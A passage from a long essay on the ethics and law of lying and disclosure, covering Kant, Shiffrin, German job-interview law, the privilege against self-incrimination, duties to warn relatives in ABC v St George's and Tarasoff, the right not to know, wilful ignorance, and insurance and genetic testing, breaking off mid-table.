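Kant adds that a liar is responsible for whatever happens next. If I tell the murderer that my friend is out, but my friend has in fact slipped away and the murderer kills him in the street, Kant holds me to blame for his death. If I tell the truth and the murderer goes upstairs and kills him, Kant calls the harm an accident. That is hard to accept, because the second death is much easier to foresee than the first.

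Kant's claim about contracts is also weaker than his argument requires. Courts refuse to enforce promises made at gunpoint, yet people still rely on contracts. A narrow and well-known exception for lies to murderers would probably do no more damage, which counts against Kant's view that even the smallest exception would make the duty of truthfulness uncertain and useless. He was right, however, that a lie can affect people other than the hearer. If many applicants lie on insurance forms, insurers have less reason to believe the ones who honestly write "no".

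### Shiffrin on when we may stop presuming truthfulness

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, shares Kant's concern for trust but thinks that we may lie to the murderer about where his victim is. She set out her account in the book *Speech Matters* (2014) and clarified it in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), a reply to her critics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

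1. People can cooperate, and settle their conflicts without violence, only if they can rationally trust that others, including their opponents, say what they believe.
2. A liar acts on a reason that would make this trust irrational if everyone openly accepted it. Lying is therefore normally wrong, even if nobody finds out.
3. The presumption that a speaker is being truthful no longer applies to information that she could not ethically provide.
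4. Anyone who voluntarily told the murderer where his victim was would be an accomplice.

So she may say something false about where the victim is.

Shiffrin calls such a situation a "justified suspended context". Ordinary politeness creates milder ones. When a guest praises a dull dinner, both guest and host understand the praise as an expression of warmth rather than a considered review.

Shiffrin's third premise is stricter than Constant's principle because it requires that giving the murderer the information would be wrong, not only that he has no right to it. The permission covers only that information. On Shiffrin's view, I may not lie to the murderer about the penalty for murder, even to frighten him off. Simpson, in a review of *Speech Matters*, adds that her account rules out inventing an elaborate story or pretending to be on his side. Shiffrin also rejects the idea that wrongdoers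 forfeit honest treatment, because they may need people they can trust in order to return to moral life.

Simpson doubts these limits are absolute. He suggests that we have strong reasons not to manipulate murderers, but an emergency can outweigh those reasons. If a community can rebuild relations with someone who has been violent, it can surely recover from a trick played on him. This seems right. A lie about the penalty for murder may damage trust a little, but it is hard to believe the damage is worse than a death.

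Shiffrin treats evasion separately from lying. A lie depends only on whether a speaker asserts something she does not believe, while deception also depends on what the listener infers, so speaker and listener may share responsibility for the mistake. Her discussion of promises suggests that it also matters how much of a compelled statement the speaker makes up herself. A shopkeeper who promises a racketeer $500 a week because he demanded exactly that owes him nothing. If she instead proposes to give his son a job, Shiffrin thinks she has some moral reason to keep her word, because she shaped the promise herself. Something similar may apply to answers, since an applicant who only writes "no" in a box the insurer designed invents less than one who makes up a medical history.

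### The German right to lie in a job interview

German employment courts let a job applicant answer an unlawful question falsely and keep the job. Haufe's *Fragerecht*, a guide for employers, explains that an employer may normally cancel the contract for fraud if the applicant knowingly gave a false answer to a permitted question and the answer was a reason for hiring her. The employer has a year from discovering the deception to cancel.

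The usual example is pregnancy. In a 1992 case reprinted in STREIT's *Frage nach Schwangerschaft bei der Einstellung unzulässig* (1993), the Federal Labour Court accepted that a woman had deceived her employer about being pregnant but upheld her contract, because the question discriminated against women whether or not any men had applied. Another judgment in STREIT traces the principle about unlawful questions to a 1957 ruling. For a time the court made an exception where the question protected the woman's health, as in a 1993 case that Haufe reproduces. But TU Dresden's *Bewerbungsgespräch*, a leaflet on job interviews, cites a 2003 ruling that the question is unlawful even if maternity law initially prevents the woman from doing the job.

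Letting a pregnant applicant refuse to answer would do little to protect her, according to Bodenbach, a lawyer in Koblenz. An applicant who isn't pregnant will usually say so, which means that most employers will take a refusal as a "yes". This is unravelling within a single interview. The applicant could tell the truth and sue for discrimination if the employer rejects her, but German law would give her compensation at most, not the job. Only a lie keeps the employer from learning what the law is meant to keep from it. A teaching text from Universität Trier accordingly compares the right to lie with self-defence.

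Comparing the applicant's lie to self-defence is helpful because self-defence permits only what a person needs to repel an attack. The comparison also avoids the gap in Constant's argument, because it makes her right to lie depend on both the employer's lack of a right to know and the fact that silence would reveal the answer.

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) went further in *6 AZR 339/11* (2012). An engineer who was retraining as a teacher signed a form declaring that prosecutors had not investigated him in the past three years. After an anonymous letter accused him of child abuse, the education authority asked prosecutors for his record. The record listed five investigations, all closed and none for child abuse. He had not known about two of them. The state dismissed him for the false declaration, and the court held the dismissal void.

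The court said that under German data protection law, an employer may ask only for what it needs to know, and only if the applicant's interest in secrecy does not outweigh its own. This contradicted the state's assumption that an employer may ask anything that no rule forbids. A school may ask a future teacher about pending investigations that bear on his suitability. But a blanket question about closed investigations went too far, because the law presumes him innocent and keeps such investigations out of the criminal register. He was therefore allowed to conceal them.

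The judgment shows the problems the doctrine can cause. The form did not distinguish between investigations, and a school has good reason to want to know about some of them. Applicants also have to guess which questions a court will later call unlawful. A pregnant woman can find this out fairly easily, but the engineer won only after his case went through three courts.

### Why the privilege protects silence and not lies

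American law has usually rejected a right to lie, but it strongly protects some refusals to answer. A witness who refuses to answer a lawful question can go to jail for contempt, but the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution makes an exception for testimony that could help convict the witness of a crime. In *Murphy v Waterfront Commission* (1964), the Supreme Court said this privilege partly reflects an unwillingness to subject suspects to the "cruel trilemma of self-accusation, perjury or contempt".

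The argument starts with a guilty witness who has to answer. If she tells the truth, she helps to convict herself. If she lies, she commits perjury, and if she refuses to answer, the judge can jail her for contempt. She faces punishment whatever she does, and it is cruel to demand that people cooperate in their own punishment.

A witness compelled to answer may face a penalty for refusing, for telling an incriminating truth, or for lying, and a legislature could free her by removing any one of these. The privilege against self-incrimination removes the penalty for refusing. Immunity removes the danger in telling the truth, since a prosecutor can promise not to use the testimony against her. In *Ullmann v United States* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a statute that let prosecutors compel testimony in this way but expressly kept the penalties for perjury. American law does not remove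 the penalty for lying. In *Bryson v United States* (1969), a union officer had falsely denied any connection with the Communist Party and argued that the government had no right to ask. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, observing that lying is not one of the ways to challenge the government's questions.

There are good reasons to let witnesses stay silent but punish them for lying. A witness who may stay silent doesn't need to lie to avoid incriminating herself. A lie can also send investigators after an innocent person, which silence alone does not do. And if guilty witnesses could lie without penalty, a jury would have less reason to believe an innocent witness who denied the crime, which is a more modest version of Kant's worry about credibility. The rules vary by country. Defendants in German criminal trials do not testify under oath, so they do not commit perjury by falsely denying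 the charge.

But silence protects an American defendant only because the law limits what others may conclude from it. Since *Griffin v California* (1965), prosecutors may not invite a jury to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. In civil cases, courts can often hold a person's silence against them. No judge can instruct an employer or insurer to disregard an applicant's silence, and the applicant may never learn what it inferred. The German and American rules are therefore less opposed than they look, because silence can be a real alternative to lying in a criminal court but usually isn't in a job interview.

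### Why companies cannot claim the privilege

American companies cannot use the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v Henkel* (1906), a grand jury investigating the tobacco trust ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that supplied the industry, to produce the company's papers. He refused. The Supreme Court held that the privilege is personal, so Hale could not claim it for the company, and that the company had none of its own. The Court reasoned that because a state creates a corporation and gives it special powers, the state may investigate how the corporation uses them. The Court did find this demand too broad, because companies have some protection against unreasonable searches.

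The argument about special powers is not very convincing, because states also license doctors, who keep their privilege. The reasons for the privilege explain its limits better, since a company cannot go to prison or suffer the distress of choosing between confession and perjury. Shiffrin similarly argues that a free thinker needs control over what to reveal, but that commercial companies are not thinkers, and market pressure narrows what they can say. Companies have nevertheless used free speech arguments against reporting laws, including laws for AI developers.

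The hard cases involve companies that are hardly distinct from their owners. Randy Braswell ran two small companies, and a grand jury ordered him to produce their records. He argued that handing them over would be a kind of testimony, because it would show that the records existed and that he had them. In *Braswell v United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. The majority said that he held the records as the companies' representative, so producing them was the companies' act. They also feared that the opposite rule would make white-collar crime much harder to prosecute. As a partial safeguard, prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell personally had handed over the records. The dissenters thought it was a fiction to treat the act as the companies', since the government was still forcing Braswell to help convict himself.

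The rule applies to organisations generally. In *McPhaul v United States* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a man could not use his own privilege to withhold the records of the Civil Rights Congress, a campaigning group, according to a Congressional Research Service summary of contempt cases. Employees still have a personal privilege when questioned about their own conduct, but if they claim it, the company must find someone else who can answer for it.

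European Union competition law gives companies a little more protection against self-incrimination. The European Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemicals firm, of joining a plastics cartel and ordered it to answer questions. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that a firm must supply facts and documents even if they help to prove a case against it. The Commission could therefore ask who had attended meetings between producers, and when. But it could not force Orkem to admit that it had broken the law, so it could not demand answers about the purpose of the producers' measures, since an honest answer might have been an admission.

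*Orkem* lets a firm refuse certain questions, but a firm that answers falsely can be fined. Individuals get broader protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the same court held that a man suspected of insider dealing could refuse to give answers that might incriminate him, and that the stricter rules for companies did not apply to him. Under *Orkem*, a firm that has found a danger in its own product would have to hand over the test results, but could leave the authorities to prove that it broke the law.

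### An applicant faces an unlawful question

The woman filling in the insurance form cannot rely on the American privilege against self-incrimination, because the insurer is not the state and a BRCA1 variant is not a crime. But she faces similar choices to the guilty witness. If she truthfully answers "yes", the insurer may ask for the result or guess it. If she refuses to answer, the insurer will probably draw the same conclusion, since her cousin and most other applicants can easily write "no".

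Kant's essay implies that she should refuse to answer. She can still close the form, so she is not yet forced to say yes or no, even though closing it means losing the policy. If she really could not avoid answering, she would have to write "yes". A carefully worded true statement would not be a lie by his definition, but she could not give one in a box that accepts only "yes" or "no".

Constant's principle is more favorable to her, because the insurer has no legal right to the answer. But the principle has to be extended somewhat to cover her case, since Constant was concerned with truths that injure other people, and this one would injure the speaker.

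Shiffrin's account could be read as either allowing or forbidding a woman to lie when an insurer asks a forbidden question about her test result. Scanlon (2017), in another review of *Speech Matters*, quotes Shiffrin as saying that a criminal's aim of using information to commit a crime suspends the presumption of truthfulness. An Australian insurer that bases its decision on a forbidden question commits an offence, which suggests that the woman may lie. But in her reply to critics, Shiffrin emphasises that giving the information would make the speaker complicit. A woman who reveals her own result is the victim of the offence and does nothing wrong by revealing it, so on this reading she may not lie. She would have a better case for lying if the insurer asked about her sister's test, which she may have no right to disclose. Greene, in *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?*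 (2019), questions whether the idea of a suspended context suits institutional settings at all.

Under the reasoning in the German employment cases, she could write "no". Those cases do not settle the question for insurance, but the same fraud provision applies to employment and insurance contracts, and her silence would be as revealing as a job applicant's. An American court following *Bryson* would probably tell her to decline to answer and complain to a regulator, but that might take months while she is trying to buy a home.

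The German answer is better here. If the insurer had obeyed the law, it would have known nothing about the test and offered her the standard price, and a false "no" puts it in the same position. Other customers bear no cost beyond the one Parliament accepted when it passed the ban. Her lie may make answers to this question less credible, but insurers were never supposed to rely on them. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people who ask questions they have no right to ask should expect lies. If every applicant refused on principle to answer, including those with nothing to hide, a refusal would reveal nothing and nobody would need to lie. But the cousin has little reason to refuse, because she would be risking her own application to help strangers.

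This permission is narrow. If the insurer then lawfully asks about a lump in her breast, she must answer truthfully. She also takes a risk if she misjudges the law. For a German applicant seeking €400,000 of cover, the original question would be lawful, and the same "no" could be fraud. Even in Australia, where the Act protects applicants who withhold a result, a court might treat a false "no" as more than withholding.

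The insurer has fewer choices because Australian law, like American law, gives companies no privilege against self-incrimination. If the regulator lawfully demands its application forms, the insurer cannot refuse on the ground that they would incriminate it.

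## What is owed to people whom the risk endangers, and may one choose not to know?

The sister and the insurer of the woman with the BRCA1 variant would both want to know her result. The insurer would use it to set a price. Telling the insurer doesn't change her chance of cancer, and if the company loses money on her policy, it can recover the loss from its other customers. Her sister has an even chance of having inherited the variant too, and if she finds out in time, scans or surgery may save her life.

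Telling a sister about the variant can prevent her death, whereas telling an insurer mostly moves money from one group of policyholders to another. As long as nobody in the earlier example knows who has the variant, the insurer can also break even by charging everyone £1,300. The sister can't average out her risk in this way, because she either has the variant or doesn't, and not knowing only stops her from doing anything about it.

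This makes a duty to tell the sister much easier to justify than a duty to tell the insurer. How the woman learned of the variant also seems to matter less. She ought to warn her sister whether she paid for the test herself or a hospital found the variant while looking for something else. The leading court cases, though, concern not relatives but professionals, who usually owe somebody else a duty of confidentiality.

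### ABC v St George's

In 2007 a man known in the English courts as XX killed his wife. A court convicted him of manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility and sent him to a psychiatric hospital, where one of his two daughters, ABC, joined him for family therapy. His doctors began to suspect that he had Huntington's disease. If he had it, each daughter had a 50% chance of inheriting it. According to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George’s Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020), the diagnosis looked probable by July 2009, but XX refused a conclusive test. He did not want his daughters to hear about the investigation because it might affect whether they had children.

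ABC became pregnant that same month and told her father and a social worker. NHS Resolution's *Case of note* gives the dates that followed. A test in November confirmed XX's disease, and he heard the result on 10 December, when ABC was more than 24 weeks pregnant, past the usual legal limit for an abortion. Her child was born in April 2010. In August a doctor accidentally told her the diagnosis, which caused her great distress. She tested positive for the disease in 2013.

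ABC sued three NHS trusts. She argued that the doctors should have overridden her father's wishes while an abortion was still possible, and that she would have taken a test and ended the pregnancy. One judge threw out the claim in 2015, the Court of Appeal revived it in 2017, and Mrs Justice Yip decided it in February 2020.

Yip found that ABC was a patient of the trust that ran the psychiatric hospital, because she attended its therapy sessions. But the duty this created did not cover another patient's confidential diagnosis, which had nothing to do with her therapy. The judge instead recognised a new duty to weigh ABC's interest in knowing her genetic risk against her father's and the public's interest in medical confidentiality. Middleton, Patch and colleagues (2020), in *Professional duties are now considered legal duties of care within genomic medicine*, stress that this duty includes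 acting on the outcome, so the hospital has to tell the relative if the balance favours telling her.

The trust objected that any such duty would make patients lose confidence in their doctors, but Yip replied that confidentiality already had exceptions and patients still trusted doctors. The trust also said that relatives might sue whatever the doctors decided, but this was already possible, and courts would allow doctors considerable latitude. Yip thought the facts too unusual to lead to the flood of claims the trust feared, since the hospital knew ABC well, knew that she was vulnerable and had little support, and expected her to help her father after his release. Although insurance law in several countries treats genetic information as a special case, Yip saw no reason to confine the duty to it, because doctors in other fields also learn facts that reveal a serious danger to someone else.

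ABC still lost. The experts disagreed about whether the doctors should have told her, and the professional guidance conflicted. The General Medical Council allowed doctors to break a confidence to avert death or serious harm, while the guidelines for psychiatrists required them to be certain that doing so was in the public interest. The trust had not breached its duty, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported not telling her.

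Yip also doubted that ABC would have ended the pregnancy. ABC would have needed counselling, a test and an abortion within a few weeks. Her sister, who later tested negative, was in early pregnancy when ABC learned of the diagnosis. ABC did not want her sister to know, and a majority of the hospital's ethics committee voted against telling her. Yip found it hard to believe that ABC would have rushed to take a test while pregnant when she did not want her pregnant sister to have the same chance. Yip's doubt is reasonable, but it may be a little hard on ABC, who by then knew how much distress the news could cause.

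The new duty is fairly weak. Mcmillan (2020), in *ABC v St George's Healthcare Trust and Ors*, suggests that it amounts to a "duty to consider" and that doctors have so much discretion that courts will rarely find a breach. PHG Foundation's *After ABC v St George's* (2020) points out that it is narrower than the guidance doctors already follow. But a hospital that never thought about the relative could now lose a case if the court concluded that proper thought would have led it to warn her.

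Doctors also had a harder decision about breaking confidence in ABC's case than in the BRCA1 example, where a warning could give the sister a chance to avoid cancer. *In the family* notes that no established treatment alters the course of Huntington's disease, so a warning could have helped ABC only with decisions, though very important ones, such as whether to have a child.

### Tarasoff and the intended victim

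The best-known American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), decided by the Supreme Court of California. The victim's parents alleged that in August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. They said he did not name her, but that she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff.

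Moore asked the campus police to help confine Poddar. They detained him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered his notes destroyed and told staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

The court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to her. This may mean warning her, telling the police or taking some other step. The ruling allowed the victim's parents to pursue their claim but did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent.

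Professional societies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because other warnings might save lives. The therapists also argued that patients will not speak openly without confidentiality. The court agreed that this mattered but concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," and said that a therapist should reveal no more than necessary.

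Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore had allegedly predicted the killing. He would have limited the duty to dangers that therapists actually predicted, because he thought their predictions too unreliable to hold them liable for dangers they should have predicted. The majority added a limited duty to find out, so a therapist can't escape liability by failing to draw a conclusion that any competent colleague would have drawn. It compared this to the liability of doctors who carelessly fail to diagnose a contagious disease that then infects someone else. In 1983 a federal appeals court went further and held that therapists who assess a patient's dangerousness must also consult the patient's earlier records.

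### Does it matter how the professional learned of the danger?

In both cases several people knew of the danger, but only some of them owed a duty to the person at risk.

| Who knew of the danger | How they learned of it | Did they owe a duty to the person at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneticists who investigated ABC's father | By investigating his symptoms | No |
| Psychiatric trust | By treating him | Yes, to weigh ABC's interest in knowing and act on the outcome |
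| Poddar's therapists | Poddar told Moore in therapy | Yes, to take reasonable care to protect Tarasoff |
| Campus police | Moore told them | No |

The geneticists helped to produce the knowledge but owed ABC no duty, because they had no close relationship with her. The police knew that a therapist thought Poddar dangerous, but had no special relationship with either him or Tarasoff. So in these cases, neither knowing about a danger nor having sought that knowledge was enough to create a duty. The duty depended on a relationship with the endangered person in ABC's case and with the dangerous person in Tarasoff's.

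Neither court asked whether the professionals had sought the information or come across it by chance. Moore heard the threat because Poddar volunteered it, and doctors discovered ABC's risk while trying to explain her father's symptoms. In 2004 a Californian appeal court extended the duty in *Tarasoff* to threats that a therapist learns of from someone other than the patient.

How the doctors learned of the risk did affect their duty. Yip said that if they had discovered it while treating ABC herself, they would have had to tell her. Because they had learned it in confidence from her father, XX, they only had to weigh the two interests. That confidentiality protected XX, not the trust. Kronman would let an oil company keep its survey secret because the company paid for it, but nobody suggested that a hospital could keep quiet about a danger to ABC because it had paid for the test that confirmed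 it.

The requirement of a close relationship is easier to defend as a limit on lawsuits than as an account of what people owe one another. Middleton and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a pilot is at risk of crashing his plane. The doctor has never met the passengers but surely has to act. They also ask what a geneticist owes to relatives whose names and addresses the patient has supplied. The geneticist could write to warn them, and it is hard to see why their safety should depend on whether they have visited the clinic.

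### The right not to know

ABC wanted the information, but some people in her position do not. A right not to know is usually a right against medical professionals, who must not give patients information about their own health that they have declined. *The Right Not to Know* cites the World Medical Association and the Council of Europe as supporters of the right. It also takes an example from Roberto Andorno, a bioethicist and legal scholar, in which a study participant named Peter declines to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Defenders of the right think the researchers must respect his answer, even if they would mean well by telling him.

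Some arguments for a right not to know appeal to harm. *The Right Not to Know* describes a study of women who suffered after others discovered that they had HIV. Some were assaulted, and some were driven to suicide. This is a good reason to be careful with information, but much of the harm came from other people learning the result, so it supports keeping results private at least as much as it supports not learning them.

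Most defenders appeal to autonomy instead. Tuija Takala, a Finnish philosopher, defended a right to "genetic ignorance", arguing that people should be free to decide how much they learn about their own genes. She and Matti Häyry later argued that the right should rest on self-determination, or running one's own life as one sees fit, rather than on a demanding ideal of rational self-government. Andorno argues that unwanted disclosure takes a decision away from the person it concerns. As *The Right to Know* explains, a doctor who justifies this as being for the patient's own good is being paternalistic in the ordinary sense. But Andorno thinks that patients who don't want to know have to say so, and that doctors may not assume it.

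Rosamond Rhodes, an American philosopher, thinks that autonomy counts against a right not to know. If people have a right to direct their own lives because they can reason about what to do, they can't use that right to avoid facts they need for reasoning well. A man deciding whether to have children or save for a long retirement makes a worse decision if he refuses to find out whether he will develop Huntington's disease at 45. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood, who work on medical ethics and law, accept that people are at liberty to avoid such information but deny that doing so makes them more autonomous. They also deny that there is a right to ignorance, if a right is something that defeats competing claims, so they would weigh a wish not to know against other people's interests on equal terms.

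Rhodes is right that ignorance can make someone's decisions worse. But people often make free choices that limit their later ones, and that doesn't usually entitle others to stop them. The man may also know that if he learned the result, he would spend the next 15 years watching for symptoms, and he may prefer to plan for both possibilities. If he alone bears the consequences, a doctor has no good reason to force the result on him.

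Harris and Keywood's other point, that the right not to know cannot simply override everyone else's interests, is harder to reject. Andorno concedes it, since he allows patients to be told what they do not want to know if this is necessary to prevent serious harm to others. They still disagree about the burden of justification, which Andorno places on the person who wants to disclose, while Harris and Keywood presume in favour of neither side.

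### When somebody else bears the risk

It can be impossible to respect the wishes of everyone in a family. In an example from *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, Francis and his son George may both have inherited the gene for Huntington's disease. George wants to know whether he has it, but Francis does not want to know whether he himself does. If George tests positive, Francis must have the gene too, and George would find it difficult to hide the result from him.

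Francis can reasonably ask George and the doctors not to tell him, but he can't reasonably ask George to remain untested, because George has his own life to plan. It is also hard for a doctor to find out a relative's wishes, because asking whether she wants to hear about a genetic risk reveals that there may be one. The trust raised a similar worry in ABC's case, but Yip did not have to settle it because ABC plainly wanted to know.

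A person's ignorance can also burden strangers. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, considers patients who refuse information and then need more care from a publicly funded health service. He argues that they may have an obligation to know but still have a right against doctors not to know. These claims are consistent because people often have a right to do something they ought not to do. A man may be wrong to refuse a cheap test that would spare the health service an expensive operation, but it may still be better for doctors not to force results on patients.

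Davies's distinction is convincing, but his example supports only a modest obligation. A health service that spends more on one patient can spread the cost over millions of taxpayers, so its position is more like the insurer's than the sister's. The obligation is much stronger if the patient's ignorance endangers a particular person, such as a sexual partner he may infect.

Even then, the patient may have an alternative to taking the test. A pilot with a family history of sudden heart failure can stop flying. A man who suspects he has a sexually transmitted infection can use condoms or abstain. Some clinics will help a person at risk of Huntington's disease to have a child without the gene, without telling that person whether they have it themselves. So the duty is often either to find out or to act as though the news were bad. Someone who takes the precautions can remain ignorant, but he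 has no claim to do so while carrying on with whatever puts others in danger.

### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Wilful ignorance means avoiding knowledge to escape the duties or blame that come with it. Criminal courts have often treated it as equivalent to knowledge. In *United States v Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who drove a car across the border from Mexico with marijuana in a secret compartment. He admitted knowing about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The court held that deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge under a law against knowingly importing drugs. Lord Clyde's account of blind-eye knowledge in the *Star Sea* case, which required suspicion and a refusal to investigate, has a similar basis. Some safety laws go further and treat firms as knowing what they should have found out.

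The equal culpability thesis in the philosophy of law is the moral claim that a person who does something harmful in wilful ignorance is as much to blame as one who does it knowingly. The usual argument is that both are equally willing to cause the harm, and that people should not be able to improve their moral position by choosing not to know.

Suppose three men have a serious sexually transmitted infection, and each has unprotected sex without mentioning it. Daniel has tested positive. Mark has symptoms and suspects the infection, but has avoided a test so that he can tell partners he knows of nothing wrong. Luke has the same symptoms and suspicion, but has avoided a test because he is terrified of the result. Mark seems as bad as Daniel, and if anything worse, because he planned to stay ignorant. Luke is reckless and deserves blame, but it is less clear that he is as bad as either of them.

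Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher, defends a qualified version of the thesis that can explain the difference. Someone who acts on a suspicion is normally reckless, and recklessness is normally less culpable than knowledge. For that person to be as culpable as someone who knew, his failure to inform himself has to be bad enough to make up for the lack of knowledge. That depends on factors such as how easily he could have checked, how much harm he risked and why he chose not to look. A court that treats every case of wilful ignorance as knowledge will therefore punish some people too severely.

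Another view is that the wrong occurs earlier, when a person breaches a duty to find out. The philosopher Holly Smith called the choice that leaves a person ignorant a "benighting act". Her idea works well when the person no longer suspects anything by the time harm occurs. A nurse who skips a class on infant resuscitation may have no idea, a year later, that she is doing it wrongly. If she is to blame, it is for skipping the class. The idea works less well for Mark. Most of his wrongdoing comes after he avoids the test, because each time he sleeps with someone he still suspects that he is infected and could still use a condom.

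Still, the idea that avoiding a test is wrong when it breaches an earlier duty helps to explain why avoidance can be wrong in one setting and innocent in another. The untested sister has no duty to her insurer to find out whether she has the BRCA1 variant. Even if she puts off the test partly to keep her premium down, she does not wrong the company, which can set that premium on the basis that she is untested. The pilot, however, has a duty to his passengers to check his heart or stop flying. Whether a person may choose not to know therefore depends mostly on whether that choice will hurt somebody else.

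### Evidence that people avoid knowing

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people use ignorance as an excuse. One participant chooses between two options that pay both her and a stranger. In the baseline version, she can see all the amounts. Option A pays her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B pays them $5 each, so she can give up $1 to raise the stranger's payment by $4. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* reports that 74% of choosers took the fair option, B.

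In the other version she still sees that A pays her $6 and B pays her $5, but the stranger's payments are hidden. They may be the same as before or swapped, in which case A is better for both of them. She can find out by clicking a button, at no cost. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of the research by Grossman and Hua (2025), reports that 44% of participants chose without clicking. Judging by the baseline, only about a quarter of them should have cared too little about the stranger to have a reason to look.

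That first experiment involved only a few dozen choosers, but Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind test that controlled for other explanations. Grossman and Hua count 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) who stayed ignorant across 14 published studies of the same game. The rate varied from 16% to 73%.

A larger meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, *Ignorance by choice* (2023), pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

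It is less clear how many of them are deliberately looking for an excuse. In his 2014 study *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Zachary Grossman varied what participants had to do to stay ignorant. Of those who had to click to see the payments, 45% stayed ignorant, compared with 25% of those who had to click either way and 3% of those who had to click to avoid the information. Grossman and Hua add that inattention may explain a sizeable share of the ignorance in these games. But inattention alone doesn't explain why people look more readily when the information is unlikely to make them feel obliged to give something up.

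The effect of the default may matter for the right not to know. If patients have to ask not to be told, as Andorno proposes, far fewer may remain ignorant than if doctors stay silent unless asked. This is only a guess, because the games leave out most of what makes a genetic test difficult. A participant risks a dollar and may cost a stranger four, while a patient may lose her peace of mind, her plans for a family or her relationship with a sister.

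The games also hide a fact about somebody else's payment, while a genetic test reveals something about the person who takes it. A man who refuses a test for Huntington's disease may be avoiding a duty to warn his children, or he may just be afraid of the disease. The experiments remove that fear to isolate the selfish motive, so they can show that the motive exists but not how often it decides what patients do. They also don't show how people respond when the stakes rise. A greater danger to others may make someone more willing to find out, but he has more reason not to if the result could also oblige him to give up a career or tell a partner something terrible.

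## Do disclosure duties stop people from being tested?

If the sister of the woman with the BRCA1 variant puts off her own test to keep her premium down, she may also delay scans or surgery that could protect her. Governments usually cite cases like hers to justify restricting what insurers may see. That justification holds only if disclosure duties keep many people from taking tests that would have done some good.

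### Why accurate news can leave people worse off

Suppose two farmers work neighbouring land. One harvests 100 sacks in wet years and nothing in dry years, and the other does the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. In spring they agree to split whatever grows, so each can count on 50 sacks. If a perfect weather forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who is going to have a crop has no reason to share it. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing. The average is still 50 sacks, but both would prefer a guaranteed 50.

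Hirshleifer (1971) made the general point in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that if news is due before people can trade, those who dislike risk would pay a well-informed outsider to withhold it. Economists now call the loss from such early news the Hirshleifer effect. Discrimination risk is an example, because nobody will insure a woman against a variant she is known to have.

The harm depends on whether people hear the news before or after they make their agreement. If the farmers sign in spring and hear the forecast in summer, they still get 50 sacks each. Hirshleifer thought that people in most markets have already traded when news arrives, so they have no reason to fear it. The sister could likewise buy life insurance before taking the test, but a 25-year-old with no mortgage or children may not think of it until long after her doctor suggests a test.

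The gain from learning something also depends on who else learns it. In Hirshleifer's main example, everyone expects 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad, and they can trade claims to either. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell her claim to bad-year corn, which she knows is worthless, and buy another 133 units of good-year corn. Her gain comes entirely from the people she trades with. If everybody learns the same thing at once, prices adjust and they all end up with the corn they would have had anyway. A woman who can hide a bad test result has a similar advantage to the secret trader, and a disclosure duty removes it.

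In the discussion so far, the news has had no practical use, but a BRCA1 result can save a life. Hirshleifer also considered news that people can act on. If farmers can plant a different crop after hearing the forecast, they have to weigh that benefit against the insurance they lose. *The Two Faces of Information*, a later working paper, puts both effects into one model and describes conditions under which even free and precise public information makes people worse off on balance. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether the sister should want the test under a disclosure duty. It depends on how much the result would help her and how much she minds the gamble on her premium.

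### An experiment with sealed envelopes

Bardey and colleagues tried to measure how people respond to that gamble. They gave each of 67 master's students in Toulouse a sealed envelope. Half of the envelopes held a red card, representing a high genetic risk, and half held a green card, representing a low one. Opening the envelope represented taking the test. The instructions did not mention genes or illness, so that the students' medical histories would not affect their answers.

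Each student made 20 pairs of choices between a sure payment and a gamble that involved opening the envelope, with one pair for each combination of four test costs and five levels of adverse selection. A letter on the envelope determined the one task for which the student was paid, and the average payment was €23. The students seem to have understood the tasks, since very few gave inconsistent answers.

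The payments came from a small insurance model. Everyone has an income of €36 and may fall ill, which costs €25.20. The chance of illness is 5/9 for a high-risk person, 1/9 for a low-risk person, and 1/3 for someone who doesn't know her risk. Prevention costs €3.60 and helps only people at high risk, but untested people pay for it too, in case they need it. The medical benefit of the test is that a low-risk person learns she can skip prevention. Insurers cover the whole loss and break even.

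Take the cheapest test, at €2. Under a disclosure duty, a student who leaves the envelope closed keeps

36 − (1/3 × 25.20) − 3.60 = €24.

If she opens it and finds a green card, she pays the low-risk premium and skips prevention:

36 − (1/9 × 25.20) − 2 = €31.20.

If she finds a red card, she pays the high-risk premium as well as the cost of prevention:

36 − (5/9 × 25.20) − 3.60 − 2 = €16.40.

Under a consent law, a student with a red card can pretend she never looked. How much she then pays depends on who else shows no result. The table gives the two extremes.

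| Regime, with a test cost of €2 | Envelope closed | Opened, green card | Opened, red card | Average if opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
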